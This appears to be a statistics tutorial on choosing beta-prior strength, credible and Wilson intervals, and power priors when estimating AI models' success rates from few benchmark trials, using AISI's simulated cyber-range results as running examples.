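# Choosing prior strength when estimating AI benchmark success rates from few trials

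## How a prior changes an estimate made from few trials

Developers and government institutes measure an AI system's abilities by how often it succeeds at set tasks. Hard tasks usually get few attempts, because a single attempt can take hours or even days, and a success rate calculated from a handful of attempts is mostly noise. Statisticians make the estimate more stable by combining that rate with a base rate, which is the success rate they would expect from similar tasks or earlier systems. Prior strength is the number of attempts that the base rate counts for. The higher it is, the less the new results move the estimate away from the base rate.

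The running example is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built the simulation. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 AISI tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished in 6 of 10.

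Each scored attempt is a trial that ends in success or failure, n is the number of trials, and s is the number of successes. April's result is s = 3 and n = 10, so the observed rate s/n is 0.3. The goal is to estimate the success rate p, the share of trials the model would complete if AISI kept running the same test indefinitely. Each p applies to one model in one set-up, so the May checkpoint has its own. The same model would also have a different p under a higher token limit, since AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and expected a higher limit to improve performance.

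Scoring whole attempts this way ignores how far each failed attempt got, so a failure at step 31 counts the same as a failure at step 2. The April attempts completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

### The noise in ten trials

Suppose that every trial succeeds with the same probability p and that no trial affects another. The binomial model then gives the probability of seeing s successes in n trials:

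P(s | n, p) = C(n, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the n trials succeed. Ten trials leave a wide range of success rates plausible. A model with p = 0.1 gets three or more successes in about 7% of ten-trial tests, and a model with p = 0.6 gets three or fewer in just over 5% of them. Neither value fits April's count well, but neither can be ruled out, and every value between them fits better.

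On its own, the rise from 3 to 6 is also weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. If nine successes were assigned at random among twenty attempts, ten for each checkpoint, the two counts would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. AISI had another reason to call the newer checkpoint stronger. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that the April version could not complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the April version of Mythos Preview, but that doesn't show that the two models have the same success rate.

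The usual error bar for a proportion, with s successes in n trials, comes from the standard error, √[(s/n)(1 − s/n)/n]. For 3 successes in 10 trials this is 0.14, and a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors each way runs from 0.02 to 0.58, which is wide but sensible. With one or two successes in ten, the lower end falls below zero. With none or ten, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to this error bar for these reasons in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many results follow a bell curve, and a few trials are not enough for that. Less extreme results are affected too. In their simulations with 100 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

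Results at both extremes, all successes and all failures, appeared in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved a harder simulated network, with no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models have an observed success rate of 1, so the usual error bar has zero width. Yet a model that fails one time in ten would still succeed twelve times in a row in 28% of twelve-trial tests. Similarly, a model with a 10% success rate would fail every trial in 35% of ten-trial tests, so a short run of failures is weak evidence that a system cannot do the task.

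A run that breaks off early counts toward neither s nor n, so if the runs that break off are the ones going badly, the observed rate comes out too high. Some other problems can't be fixed by statistical adjustment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats that include disabled safeguards, no human defenders, and a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. More runs would make the estimate of p more precise, but it would still be an estimate for a network with a misconfigured router.

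### The beta prior and its update

A prior is a probability distribution over p that an evaluator holds before seeing the trials. For success rates the standard choice is the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Textbooks give it two parameters, α and β. It is easier to think about when written with the base rate m, which is the mean of the distribution, and the prior strength κ, with α = κm and β = κ(1 − m). The density at p is then proportional to

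p^(κm − 1) · (1 − p)^(κ(1 − m) − 1)

and its standard deviation is √[m(1 − m)/(κ + 1)]. A larger κ packs the distribution more tightly around m. With a base rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.17 at κ = 2, 0.09 at κ = 10 and 0.04 at κ = 50. Somebody who picks κ = 50 is claiming to know, before any trial, that p is very probably below 0.2.

Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior density by the probability of the observed trials. The binomial formula contributes p^s and (1 − p)^(n − s), and since these have the same form as the prior, the exponents simply add. The product is another beta distribution, the posterior:

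Beta(κm + s, κ(1 − m) + n − s)

So the prior behaves like a record of earlier trials, κm of them successes and κ(1 − m) failures, to which the evaluator adds the new successes and failures. (Neither number has to be whole.) The strength of the posterior is κ + n, and it can serve in turn as the prior for the next batch of trials, as long as p has not changed in the meantime. Its mean is

(s + κm)/(n + κ)

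which one can rearrange into

[n/(n + κ)] · (s/n) + [κ/(n + κ)] · m

The estimate is a weighted average of the observed rate and the base rate. The observed rate gets weight n/(n + κ), where n is the number of trials and κ is the prior strength, and the base rate gets the rest. When n equals κ, the two count equally. For any fixed κ, the base rate's weight approaches zero as n grows, so the choice of prior usually matters little for a benchmark with thousands of trials.

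The table applies a base rate of 0.1 for The Last Ones to both of AISI's results. This rate is invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Prior strength κ | Prior | Weight on the data | Estimate after 3/10 | Estimate after 6/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 10 | Beta(1, 9) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | Beta(5, 45) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

In the row for κ = 10, the prior counts as one success in ten earlier trials. Adding the three successes in ten from AISI's April test gives four in twenty, or 0.20. Statisticians call this pull towards the base rate shrinkage, and it also reduces the differences between estimates. The two checkpoints' observed rates differ by 0.30, but their estimates differ by 0.25 at κ = 2, 0.15 at κ = 10 and 0.05 at κ = 50. An evaluator using the strongest of these priors would report almost no change between April and May.

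A prior is most obviously useful when the observed success rate is extreme. With an invented base rate of 0.1 and κ = 10, zero successes in ten trials gives an estimate of 0.05 instead of 0. But a prior that is too strong can make an estimate worse. For the twelve successes in twelve trials on Zero Energy, the same base rate gives a reasonable estimate of 0.87 with κ = 2, but an unreasonably low 0.27 with κ = 50.

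The posterior also shows how uncertain the estimate is. After 3 successes in 10 trials with κ = 10, the posterior is Beta(4, 16), which gives a 95% credible interval of 0.06 to 0.40. Given the prior and the model, p has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. Raising κ to 50 reduces the posterior's standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.04. The data are the same in both cases, so the extra precision comes entirely from the prior and is only as justified as the evaluator's choice of 50.

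A formal reason to report the posterior mean is that it has the smallest expected squared error of any estimator. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in recommending that evaluators rank language models by the posterior mean. The expectation is taken over success rates drawn from the prior, so the guarantee does not hold if the prior describes the wrong population of tasks or systems.

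### From the estimate to further trials

Often the practical question concerns what the system will do next. If p were known, the binomial formula would answer it. Since p is uncertain, one averages the binomial over the posterior, and the result is the beta-binomial distribution. Write a = κm + s and b = κ(1 − m) + n − s for the posterior's two parameters. The probability of x successes in N further trials is

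P(x | N) = C(N, x) · B(x + a, N − x + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. The expected number of successes is N·a/(a + b), the same as for a binomial whose p is the posterior mean. The spread is larger. The variance is the binomial one multiplied by (a + b + N)/(a + b + 1), because two sources of uncertainty are at work: luck in the individual trials, and ignorance of p.

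For the April checkpoint with κ = 10, a is 4 and b is 16, so the expected number of successes in ten more attempts is two. The chance of no successes is 16%, compared with 11% under a binomial with p fixed at 0.2. The chance of six or more is 2.2%, compared with 0.6% under the same binomial. Plugging a single best guess into the binomial formula therefore understates the chance of very low and very high counts.

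Prior strength affects this prediction more than it affected the estimate. Although the two priors have the same mean, the chance of six or more successes is 7.6% with κ = 2 and 0.2% with κ = 50. AISI later saw six successes in ten attempts, but with a newer checkpoint, so the May result does not show which prediction for the April model was better.

### One task many times, or many tasks once

The arithmetic so far applies to repeated attempts at a single task, but many benchmark scores are averages over a collection of tasks. In the April evaluation, AISI also gave Mythos Preview a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The model succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, averaged over five runs of each.

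An average success rate of 73% could mean that the model has a 0.73 chance of solving each task, or that it always solves 73% of the tasks and never solves the others. Over five runs, it would solve about 99.9% of the tasks at least once in the first case but only 73% in the second, and more runs would not raise the second figure. Five runs on each of twenty tasks give a hundred results, but in the second case the later runs only repeat the first. The hundred results then provide only as much information as twenty independent trials about how the model would do on new tasks of the same type.

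Hariri and colleagues set out results as a table with a row for each question and a column for each trial, and give each question its own underlying success probability. The benchmark score is the average of those probabilities. If ten tasks are picked at random and each is attempted once, the number of successes is still binomial, but p is the average success probability over the whole population of tasks, not the probability for any one task.

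The beta distribution can describe this variation too. In one of their simulations, Bowyer and colleagues draw each task's success rate from a beta distribution defined, as here, by a mean and a concentration. The tasks' rates are nearly equal when the concentration is large and spread out when it is small. κ can therefore describe a set of tasks as well as a person's beliefs. If The Last Ones were one task drawn from a family of similar tasks, m would be the family's average success rate and κ would measure how closely the tasks' rates cluster around that average.

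A base rate has to come from the right family of tests. Suppose the 73% average on capture-the-flag challenges from the same AISI evaluation were used as the base rate for The Last Ones. With κ = 10, three successes in ten would then give an estimate of 0.52, compared with 0.20 under the invented base rate of 0.1. AISI notes that capture-the-flag challenges test particular skills in isolation, while the network attack requires a model to chain dozens of steps together. The capture-the-flag average is therefore a doubtful guide to success on The Last Ones, and a prior based on it should count for few trials.

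The hard part is deciding how few trials the prior should count as. Hariri and colleagues suggest using an older version of a model to supply the prior for a newer one, and their method gives each earlier trial the same weight as a new one. If April's ten attempts are treated that way, with m = 0.3 and κ = 10, May's 6 out of 10 becomes an estimate of 0.45, as though the two checkpoints were one system. AISI reports that the newer checkpoint was stronger across its cyber tests, which is a reason to use a smaller κ but not to ignore April altogether. The ten May trials can't determine κ, because they all come from a single success rate p and so give almost no information about how widely such rates vary. An evaluator could instead use a default prior worth one or two trials, or estimate κ from results on other tasks. Either way, the choice of κ needs a justification from outside the ten trials,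 and the estimate for the May checkpoint can range from 0.18 to 0.52 depending on the basis for that choice.

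## Default priors worth two trials or fewer

An evaluator without a reliable base rate can use a default prior, which sets the base rate at one half and is weak enough that a handful of trials outweighs it. The usual choices are beta distributions with two equal parameters, so they differ only in κ.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has κ = 2 and treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its posterior mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. Forecasters also apply this rule to years instead of attempts. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), has κ = 1 and puts more probability near 0 and 1. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), has κ = 0.

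| Prior | κ | Mean after 0/10 | 95% upper bound after 0/10 | Mean after 3/10 | Mean after 12/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 8.3% | 24% | 33% | 93% |
| Jeffreys | 1 | 4.5% | 17% | 32% | 96% |
| Haldane | 0 | 0% | none | 30% | 100% |

The choice of prior hardly matters after three successes in ten trials, but it does after ten failures, when the Haldane prior breaks down. Its density is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which has infinite area, so it isn't a proper probability distribution. With at least one success and one failure, the posterior is proper and its mean is the observed success rate. After only failures, the posterior still has infinite area near zero, so there is no credible interval to report, which is the same problem as the zero-width error bar.

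The uniform and Jeffreys priors give quite different probabilities for very low success rates, though they look similar otherwise. After ten failures, the probability that the success rate is below 1% is 10% under the uniform prior and 35% under the Jeffreys prior. The choice between them therefore strongly affects the support for a claim that a system "almost certainly can't" do a task, even though textbooks describe both priors as uninformative.

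No prior is neutral in every respect. If p is uniform, then p², the chance that two attempts both succeed, is not uniform, because half of its probability lies below 0.25. Jeffreys derived his prior from a rule that gives an equivalent prior whether the evaluator starts from p or p². The Haldane prior is flat on the scale of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

### How high p could be after no successes

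After a run of failures, the upper bound on p is usually more useful than the estimate. One way to get a bound needs no prior. Find the success rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For ten failures it gives 30%, a little above the exact answer of 26%, and for a hundred failures both are about 3%. With this bound, an evaluator needs about 300 failures and no successes to show that a success rate is below 1%.

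The uniform prior leads to the same equation with n + 1 in place of n, as if the system had failed once more. After ten failures, this lowers the bound from 26% to 24%. The Jeffreys prior is worth only one trial, but it lowers the bound to 17%, a drop of nine points without any more data.

The rule of three also bounds the failure rate when every trial succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 trials on Zero Energy, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 25% by the rule of three, or 22% by exact calculation.

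### Frequentist intervals that also shrink

Frequentist methods treat p as fixed and aim for an interval that would contain it in 95% of repeated experiments, whatever its value. The Wilson interval keeps every value of p that satisfies

|s/n − p| ≤ z · √[p(1 − p)/n]

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The usual error bar has the observed rate under the square root, whereas Wilson's formula has the candidate value p. Solving for p gives an interval with its centre at

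(s + z²/2)/(n + z²)

This is the posterior mean for a base rate of one half and κ = z² = 3.84. A method with no prior therefore pulls the centre of its interval towards one half more strongly than the uniform prior does. The equivalence is only arithmetical, because the same formula adds 6.6 imaginary trials at 99% confidence, and beliefs about a model should not depend on the confidence level someone wants to report.

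The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every p that an exact binomial test with 2.5% in each tail would not reject. It guarantees at least 95% coverage for every p. Its lower end is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(s, n − s + 1), and its upper end is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(s + 1, n − s). Compared with the uniform prior's posterior, Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), the lower end uses one fewer success and the upper end uses one fewer failure, so the interval is always wider than the equal-tailed 95% interval from that posterior.

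| 95% interval | 0/10 | 3/10 | 12/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual error bar | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 76% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% | 74% to 100% |
| Uniform prior | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% | 75% to 99.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues show the same contrast on a real 20-question tool-use benchmark from the software company LangChain. A model has 26 tools, one for each letter of the alphabet, and must call them in the right order to spell out a string. For some models the usual error bar has zero width, and for others it extends below 0 or above 1. With 20 questions, any score of 1 to 3 or 17 to 19 puts it out of range. The alternatives stay between 0 and 1 and keep a sensible width.

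### The simulated evaluations

Nobody knows the true p on a real benchmark, so Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated evaluations, where they did know it. They drew 100 success rates from the uniform distribution and generated 200 sets of results from each rate at each of n = 3, 10, 30 and 100. They repeated these 80,000 simulated evaluations five times with different random seeds. For each set of results they computed the usual error bar, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, a credible interval from the uniform prior, and a bootstrap interval, which resamples the observed results 10,000 times and takes the spread of the resampled averages.

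The usual error bar and the bootstrap both fell well short of their stated coverage. At n = 100, the usual 95% error bar covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from evaluations with no successes or no failures, where the bar has zero width and always misses the true rate. When p is uniform, every count from 0 to n is equally likely, so these evaluations make up 2 in 101 of those simulated at n = 100 and half of those at n = 3. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals had close to the right coverage at every sample size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single success rate.

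The simulation drew its success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that the method's 95% credible intervals have 95% coverage on average. The result is therefore evidence against the usual error bar, but it does not by itself support the uniform prior.

The paper tests this by keeping the uniform prior for the analysis but drawing the true rates from other distributions: Beta(10, 10), centred on 50%, Beta(100, 20), centred on 83%, and Beta(20, 100), centred on 17%. The credible intervals were too wide because the uniform prior did not account for how closely the true rates clustered, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as n grew. The intervals' coverage generally stayed at or above that of the usual error bar. Runs with p fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 gave similar results.

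These checks answer most of the objection, and an exact calculation at a fixed rate supports them. For a hard task with p = 5% and ten trials, the usual error bar contains the true rate only 40% of the time, while the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals contain it 91% of the time and Clopper-Pearson 99%. However, none of the paper's alternative distributions reaches the rates closest to zero, where the uniform prior can fail completely. With ten trials, its interval starts at 0.2% even when every trial fails, so it can never contain a true rate of 0.1%. This happens because the interval conventionally cuts 2.5% from each end of the posterior. After no successes, an evaluator should report a one-sided upper bound.

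### Grouped questions and comparisons between models

All of these intervals assume independent trials, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Bowyer and colleagues tested this case with the simulation described earlier, treating each passage as a task with its own beta-distributed success rate. When the strength of that distribution, which they call d, is 1, two answers about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5, and a hundred questions spread over twenty passages give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

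Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at all sample sizes. Clustered standard errors, the standard frequentist correction, gave coverage that was too low when there was little data, and so did the methods that ignored the groups. A mild prior on the overall rate therefore doesn't make up for treating related questions as independent. The successful method puts a uniform prior on the overall rate and a second prior on d. It draws 10,000 pairs of values from these priors, weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of correct answers per passage, and computes the interval from the weighted draws. Its coverage also stayed close to correct when the true overall rates came from the three non-uniform distributions.

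Default priors also allow a direct comparison between two models. Applying the paper's method to The Last Ones, with separate uniform priors for the two checkpoints, gives a 90% probability that the May version of Mythos Preview has a higher success rate than the April version. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result that Fisher's exact test, the traditional frequentist test for two proportions, matches a pair of very conservative priors, one adding a success to the first model and the other adding a failure to the second. Each of these priors is worth one trial. Using them here, with the success added to April's count and the failure to May's, lowers the probability from 90% to 82%.

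### The case for frequentist defaults

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, takes the frequentist side. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses a statistical method to suit the type and amount of data, based on simulations with both artificial results and samples from real benchmarks. For a single success rate with 15 to 100 trials, evalstats chooses the Wilson interval. Arawjo also advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 trials, and agrees with Bowyer and colleagues on both points.

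The two papers disagree about how to compare models that answer the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' answers, and in their simulations it had much better coverage than the alternatives at small n. Arawjo finds that an older frequentist formula, the Bonett-Price interval, does better than this Bayesian method on worst-case coverage and false positives, and runs much faster. The Bayesian method also gets worse beyond about 125 questions. Bonett-Price is also a form of shrinkage, because it adds two imaginary questions to the data, one that only the first model solved and one that only the second solved.

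The disagreement is about what coverage should mean. A 95% credible interval has 95% coverage averaged over the prior, so its coverage can be poor at some success rates if it is high at others. Arawjo looks at the worst case across scenarios because an average can hide poor coverage at particular success rates. That is a good reason to prefer Wilson when an evaluator doesn't know which success rates are typical and only wants an interval. It is less persuasive when the evaluator needs a probability, such as the probability that p exceeds a safety threshold, because a frequentist interval does not provide one.

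Below 15 trials, evalstats reports no statistics. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely informed by the simulations. AISI's sets of ten attempts would fall below it. Reporting no interval avoids a misleading one, but anyone who has to act on three successes in ten must still form some view of p.

### A weak prior on every task

A prior worth two trials stops being weak when an evaluator places it on every task in a benchmark. Suppose a model attempts 50 problems once each and solves one, for an observed rate of 2%. With a separate uniform prior on each problem, the solved problem gets an estimate of 2/3 and each of the 49 others gets 1/3. The average over the benchmark is then

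(2/3 + 49 · 1/3)/50 = 34%

A single uniform prior on the overall rate gives (1 + 1)/(50 + 2) = 3.8%.

Both calculations use κ = 2, but the separate priors add two imaginary trials for every problem, for a total of 100 imaginary trials, half of them successes, compared with 50 real ones. Separate priors also amount to a strong assumption that the benchmark as a whole is of medium difficulty, even when they are meant to assume nothing. If 50 success rates are independent and uniform, high and low values mostly cancel out, so before any attempt their average has a 95% probability of lying between about 42% and 58%.

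Adding problems makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 5,000 problems, one attempt at each and 2% solved, the estimate is still 34%, but its standard deviation drops from 3.3 percentage points to 0.3. Only more attempts per problem bring the estimate closer to the observed rate. If that rate stays at 2%, the estimate falls to 16% with five attempts at each problem and to 3.2% with eighty.

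Hariri and colleagues put a uniform prior on every question in this way, and for their main purpose, ranking models, it does no harm. Write a for a model's average observed success rate and n for the number of attempts at each question. Their estimate for a benchmark scored as right or wrong is

(n · a + 1)/(n + 2)

This estimate increases with *a*, so it ranks models in the same order as their plain averages, however few attempts there are. They prove the same for graded scores. In the 50-problem example, a model that solves ten problems gets 40% and still ranks above the model on 34%, although the gap between them shrinks from 18 points to 6.

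The order is only safe if every model has the same number of attempts per question. Suppose one model solves 10% of the problems with one attempt at each, while another succeeds in 20% of its attempts with ten at each. Their estimates are 37% and 25%, and the weaker result ranks higher because the prior has had more influence on it. (Adding an older model's results as prior trials changes the formula again.)

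The main mistake is reading the estimate as a success rate. This does little damage in the paper's reference rankings, where 80 attempts per question leave the prior with only about 2% of the weight, but with one attempt per question the prior gets two thirds. The paper's rule for converting the Bayesian standard deviation into one for the plain average doesn't help much here either. It multiplies by (n + 2)/n, which with one attempt turns 3.3 points into 10, and an observed rate of 2% plus or minus 10 points isn't useful for a hard benchmark.

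Other summaries can be just as sensitive to the prior. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) also give each prompt an independent beta prior. They use the posteriors to estimate the average success rate, the lowest success rate on any prompt, and the number of prompts above a chosen threshold. With uniform priors, the expected number of problems that the model solves more than half the time would be 13 in the 50-problem example, although it has solved only one. Uniform priors can also make the estimate of the lowest rate too low. If a model refused each of 100 harmful prompts ten times out of ten, the median estimate of its refusal rate on the worst prompt would be 64%.

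Kher and colleagues call independence a practical starting point and suggest that later work could relax it. The low figure for refusals may or may not be reasonable, depending on how much we can learn about the hundredth prompt from 99 safe ones. Using independent priors means assuming we can learn nothing. Bowyer and colleagues' model for grouped questions avoids this assumption by drawing all the tasks' success rates from one distribution with an unknown mean, so a failure on one problem lowers the estimate for the others. With one attempt at each of the 50 problems, it gives an overall rate of 3.8%, the same as the single uniform prior.

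## How much weight a base rate deserves when it may be wrong

The right prior strength depends on how far off the base rate is likely to be. A default prior leaves out most of what an evaluator knows about similar tasks or earlier models. An informed base rate with a larger κ uses that knowledge, but pulls the estimate towards the wrong value if the base rate is wrong.

Let δ be the miss, m − p, which is the gap between the base rate and the true success rate. If an evaluator repeated the same n trials many times, s would average np, so the estimate (s + κm)/(n + κ) would average (np + κm)/(n + κ). That differs from p by

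κδ/(n + κ)

which is the estimate's bias. The estimate also varies from one repetition to the next because s does, and its variance is np(1 − p)/(n + κ)². The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

[np(1 − p) + κ²δ²]/(n + κ)²

A larger κ lowers the variance and raises the bias. The slope of this expression with respect to κ has the same sign as κδ² − p(1 − p), so the error falls until

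κ = p(1 − p)/δ²

and rises from there. The best κ doesn't depend on n. New trials already reduce the base rate's share of the weight, κ/(n + κ), so there is no reason to lower κ as well when more of them come in.

At the best κ, the mean squared error is p(1 − p)/(n + κ), the same as the observed rate would have after n + κ real trials. A base rate that misses by δ is therefore worth p(1 − p)/δ² trials, even if it was calculated from thousands of results. For a success rate of 0.3, a base rate is worth 21 trials if it misses by 0.1, about 5 if it misses by 0.2, and about 1.3 if it misses by 0.4. The same miss matters more when successes are rare. If p is 0.02, a base rate of 0.12 also misses by 0.1 but is worth only about two trials.

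The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points, for ten trials with p = 0.3.

| Prior strength κ | Base rate off by 10 points | Off by 20 points | Off by 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (observed rate) | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 21.3 |
| 50 | 8.7 | 16.8 | 33.4 |
| Best κ | 8.2 (κ = 21) | 11.7 (κ = 5) | 13.6 (κ = 1.3) |

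A prior worth two trials reduces the error a little in every column. A prior worth fifty trials works very well when the base rate is nearly right, but it more than doubles the error when the base rate is off by 40 percentage points.

### When shrinkage does worse than the observed rate

The observed rate has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two errors against each other and simplifying shows that shrinkage does worse when

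δ² > p(1 − p) · (1/n + 2/κ)

If the base rate misses the true success rate by less than the standard error of the observed rate, √[p(1 − p)/n], no prior strength makes the estimate worse on average than the observed rate. With ten trials and p = 0.3, the standard error is 14.5 points, so a base rate within 14 points of the truth would be more accurate than the observed rate even if the evaluator ignored the trials. For larger misses, the prior makes the estimate worse once κ exceeds a limit, which in the same example is about 22 for a 20-point miss and 3 for a 40-point miss. The limit falls as n grows but never drops below twice the best κ.

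A prior that is too strong does more damage than one that is too weak. With the same 20-point miss and ten trials, the best κ gives a mean squared error 34% lower than the observed rate does. A κ ten times too small still lowers the error by 9%, while a κ ten times too large raises it by 37%. An evaluator who is unsure how strong to make the prior should therefore choose the weaker one.

Nobody knows δ for the task in hand, since anyone who did could subtract it from the base rate and have the answer. But an evaluator may have some idea of how large the misses usually are. In that case the best κ is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of δ², over all the tasks or models for which the evaluator would use that base rate. If those success rates follow a beta distribution with mean m, the ratio is exactly that distribution's κ. The error formula and Bayes' rule therefore recommend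 the same prior. With δ as the typical miss, rearranging the formula for the prior's standard deviation gives κ from the base rate:

κ = m(1 − m)/δ² − 1

With a base rate of 0.1, a typical miss of 0.1 gives κ = 8, and a typical miss of 0.2 gives κ = 1.25. Estimating the typical miss requires results from several tasks.

### Earlier models as prior data

The obvious base rate for a new model is its predecessor's success rate on the same test. Hariri and colleagues also suggest using a full-precision model's results for a quantized version (one compressed to use fewer computing resources), and a base model's results for a fine-tuned one. They tested the idea in a simulation where they knew every true success rate.

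The simulation has eight synthetic models and 30 questions. Each model's success probability on each question is drawn from a beta distribution. The distribution's mean rises from the first model to the eighth, and the models' average success rates range from 30% to 75%. To imitate an update, the simulation randomly adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from each of the two beta parameters, then draws new success probabilities. The order of the eight models changes in about 86% of the simulated updates, but the changes are modest. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averages 0.88 between the old order and the new.

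The task is to rank the updated models from n new trials per question plus D trials per question borrowed from each model's previous version. Hariri and colleagues compared D = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with 50,000 replicates for each combination of D and n. The old trials count in full, on top of the uniform prior on each question. If a model's average score is *a* in the new trials and *b* in the old ones, its estimate is

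(n · a + D · b + 1)/(n + D + 2)

With only one new trial per question, rankings that borrowed from old results were closer to the true order than rankings from a uniform prior, which caught up as trials were added. With heavy borrowing, including D = 16, the rankings that used old results later became less accurate than the uniform-prior rankings. Hariri and colleagues conclude that the prior should be large enough to nudge the ranking without outweighing the updated models' own results, and they leave practical guidelines for D to future work.

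The error formula gives a rough idea of where the line falls in this simulation. From the published settings, one can work out that an update typically moves a model's true average by about six points. One trial on each of 30 questions gives an average with a variance of about 0.007, and dividing that by the squared miss of about 0.0034 gives 2. So by squared error, a previous version's score is worth about two trials per question, and sixteen at full weight is far too many. (Rankings are a little more forgiving, because a miss that is the same for every model doesn't change their order.)

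Old results may be more or less informative about a real update than about a simulated one. The simulation draws every question's success probability afresh, so a question that was hard for the old version is no more likely than any other to be hard for the new one. On a real benchmark, difficulty usually carries over, which makes old results more informative. But a simulated update shifts a model's expected score by at most seven points and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Developers release new versions because they are better, so old scores mostly underestimate new ones, and the error can be much larger than in the simulation.

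### Counting old trials at a discount

Medical researchers have also long had to decide how much weight to give earlier studies of a similar treatment. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, give an example from toxicology. If 4 of 50 exposed animals develop a tumour and none of 50 unexposed animals do, the difference is not statistically significant. But if many past experiments show that the tumour is extremely rare in that strain, the four cases are hard to attribute to chance.

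Their solution, the power prior, takes the likelihood of the old data and raises it to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. For s₀ successes in n₀ old trials, the likelihood is proportional to p^s₀ · (1 − p)^(n₀ − s₀). Raising it to the power a₀ multiplies both exponents by a₀, so each old trial counts as a fraction a₀ of a new one. With a uniform prior as the starting point, the prior for the new trials is

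Beta(1 + a₀s₀, 1 + a₀(n₀ − s₀))

Setting a₀ to 0 discards the old trials, and setting it to 1 pools them with the new ones, as Hariri and colleagues do. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* uses the same beta form to bring results from adults into a study of children, with an example weight of 0.5.

On The Last Ones, the May checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 in April. If we use the April results as the old data in a power prior, the estimated success rate for May is 58% with a₀ = 0, 50% with a₀ = 0.5 and 45% with a₀ = 1.

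Ibrahim and Chen advise against relying on a single weight, and recommend repeating the analysis with both small and large ones. In their AIDS example, the evidence that the drug worked depended on how much they chose to borrow from an earlier study. They used that study of 823 patients as prior data for a study of 183, and treated the weight, a₀, as unknown, with a beta prior. With a prior that favoured neither low nor high weights, the posterior mean of a₀ was 0.02, which makes the old study worth about 16 patients. With a prior that strongly favoured full borrowing, it was 0.53, or about 436 patients. The 95% interval for the treatment's effect excluded zero only with the second prior.

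The data can't settle a₀ because two sets of results contain only one comparison between old and new. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) shows that an estimated a₀ always discounts the old data to some extent, even when the two sets agree. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) proves that with enough data the estimate goes to zero if there is any discrepancy at all, and doesn't settle at one if there is none.

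If an evaluator can say how much the success rate has probably changed, a₀ follows from the error formula. A base rate from old trials misses for two reasons: the success rate has changed by δ since then, and n₀ trials measured the old rate with some noise. When p(1 − p) is about the same for both versions, adding the noise to δ² gives

1/κ = 1/n₀ + δ²/[p(1 − p)]

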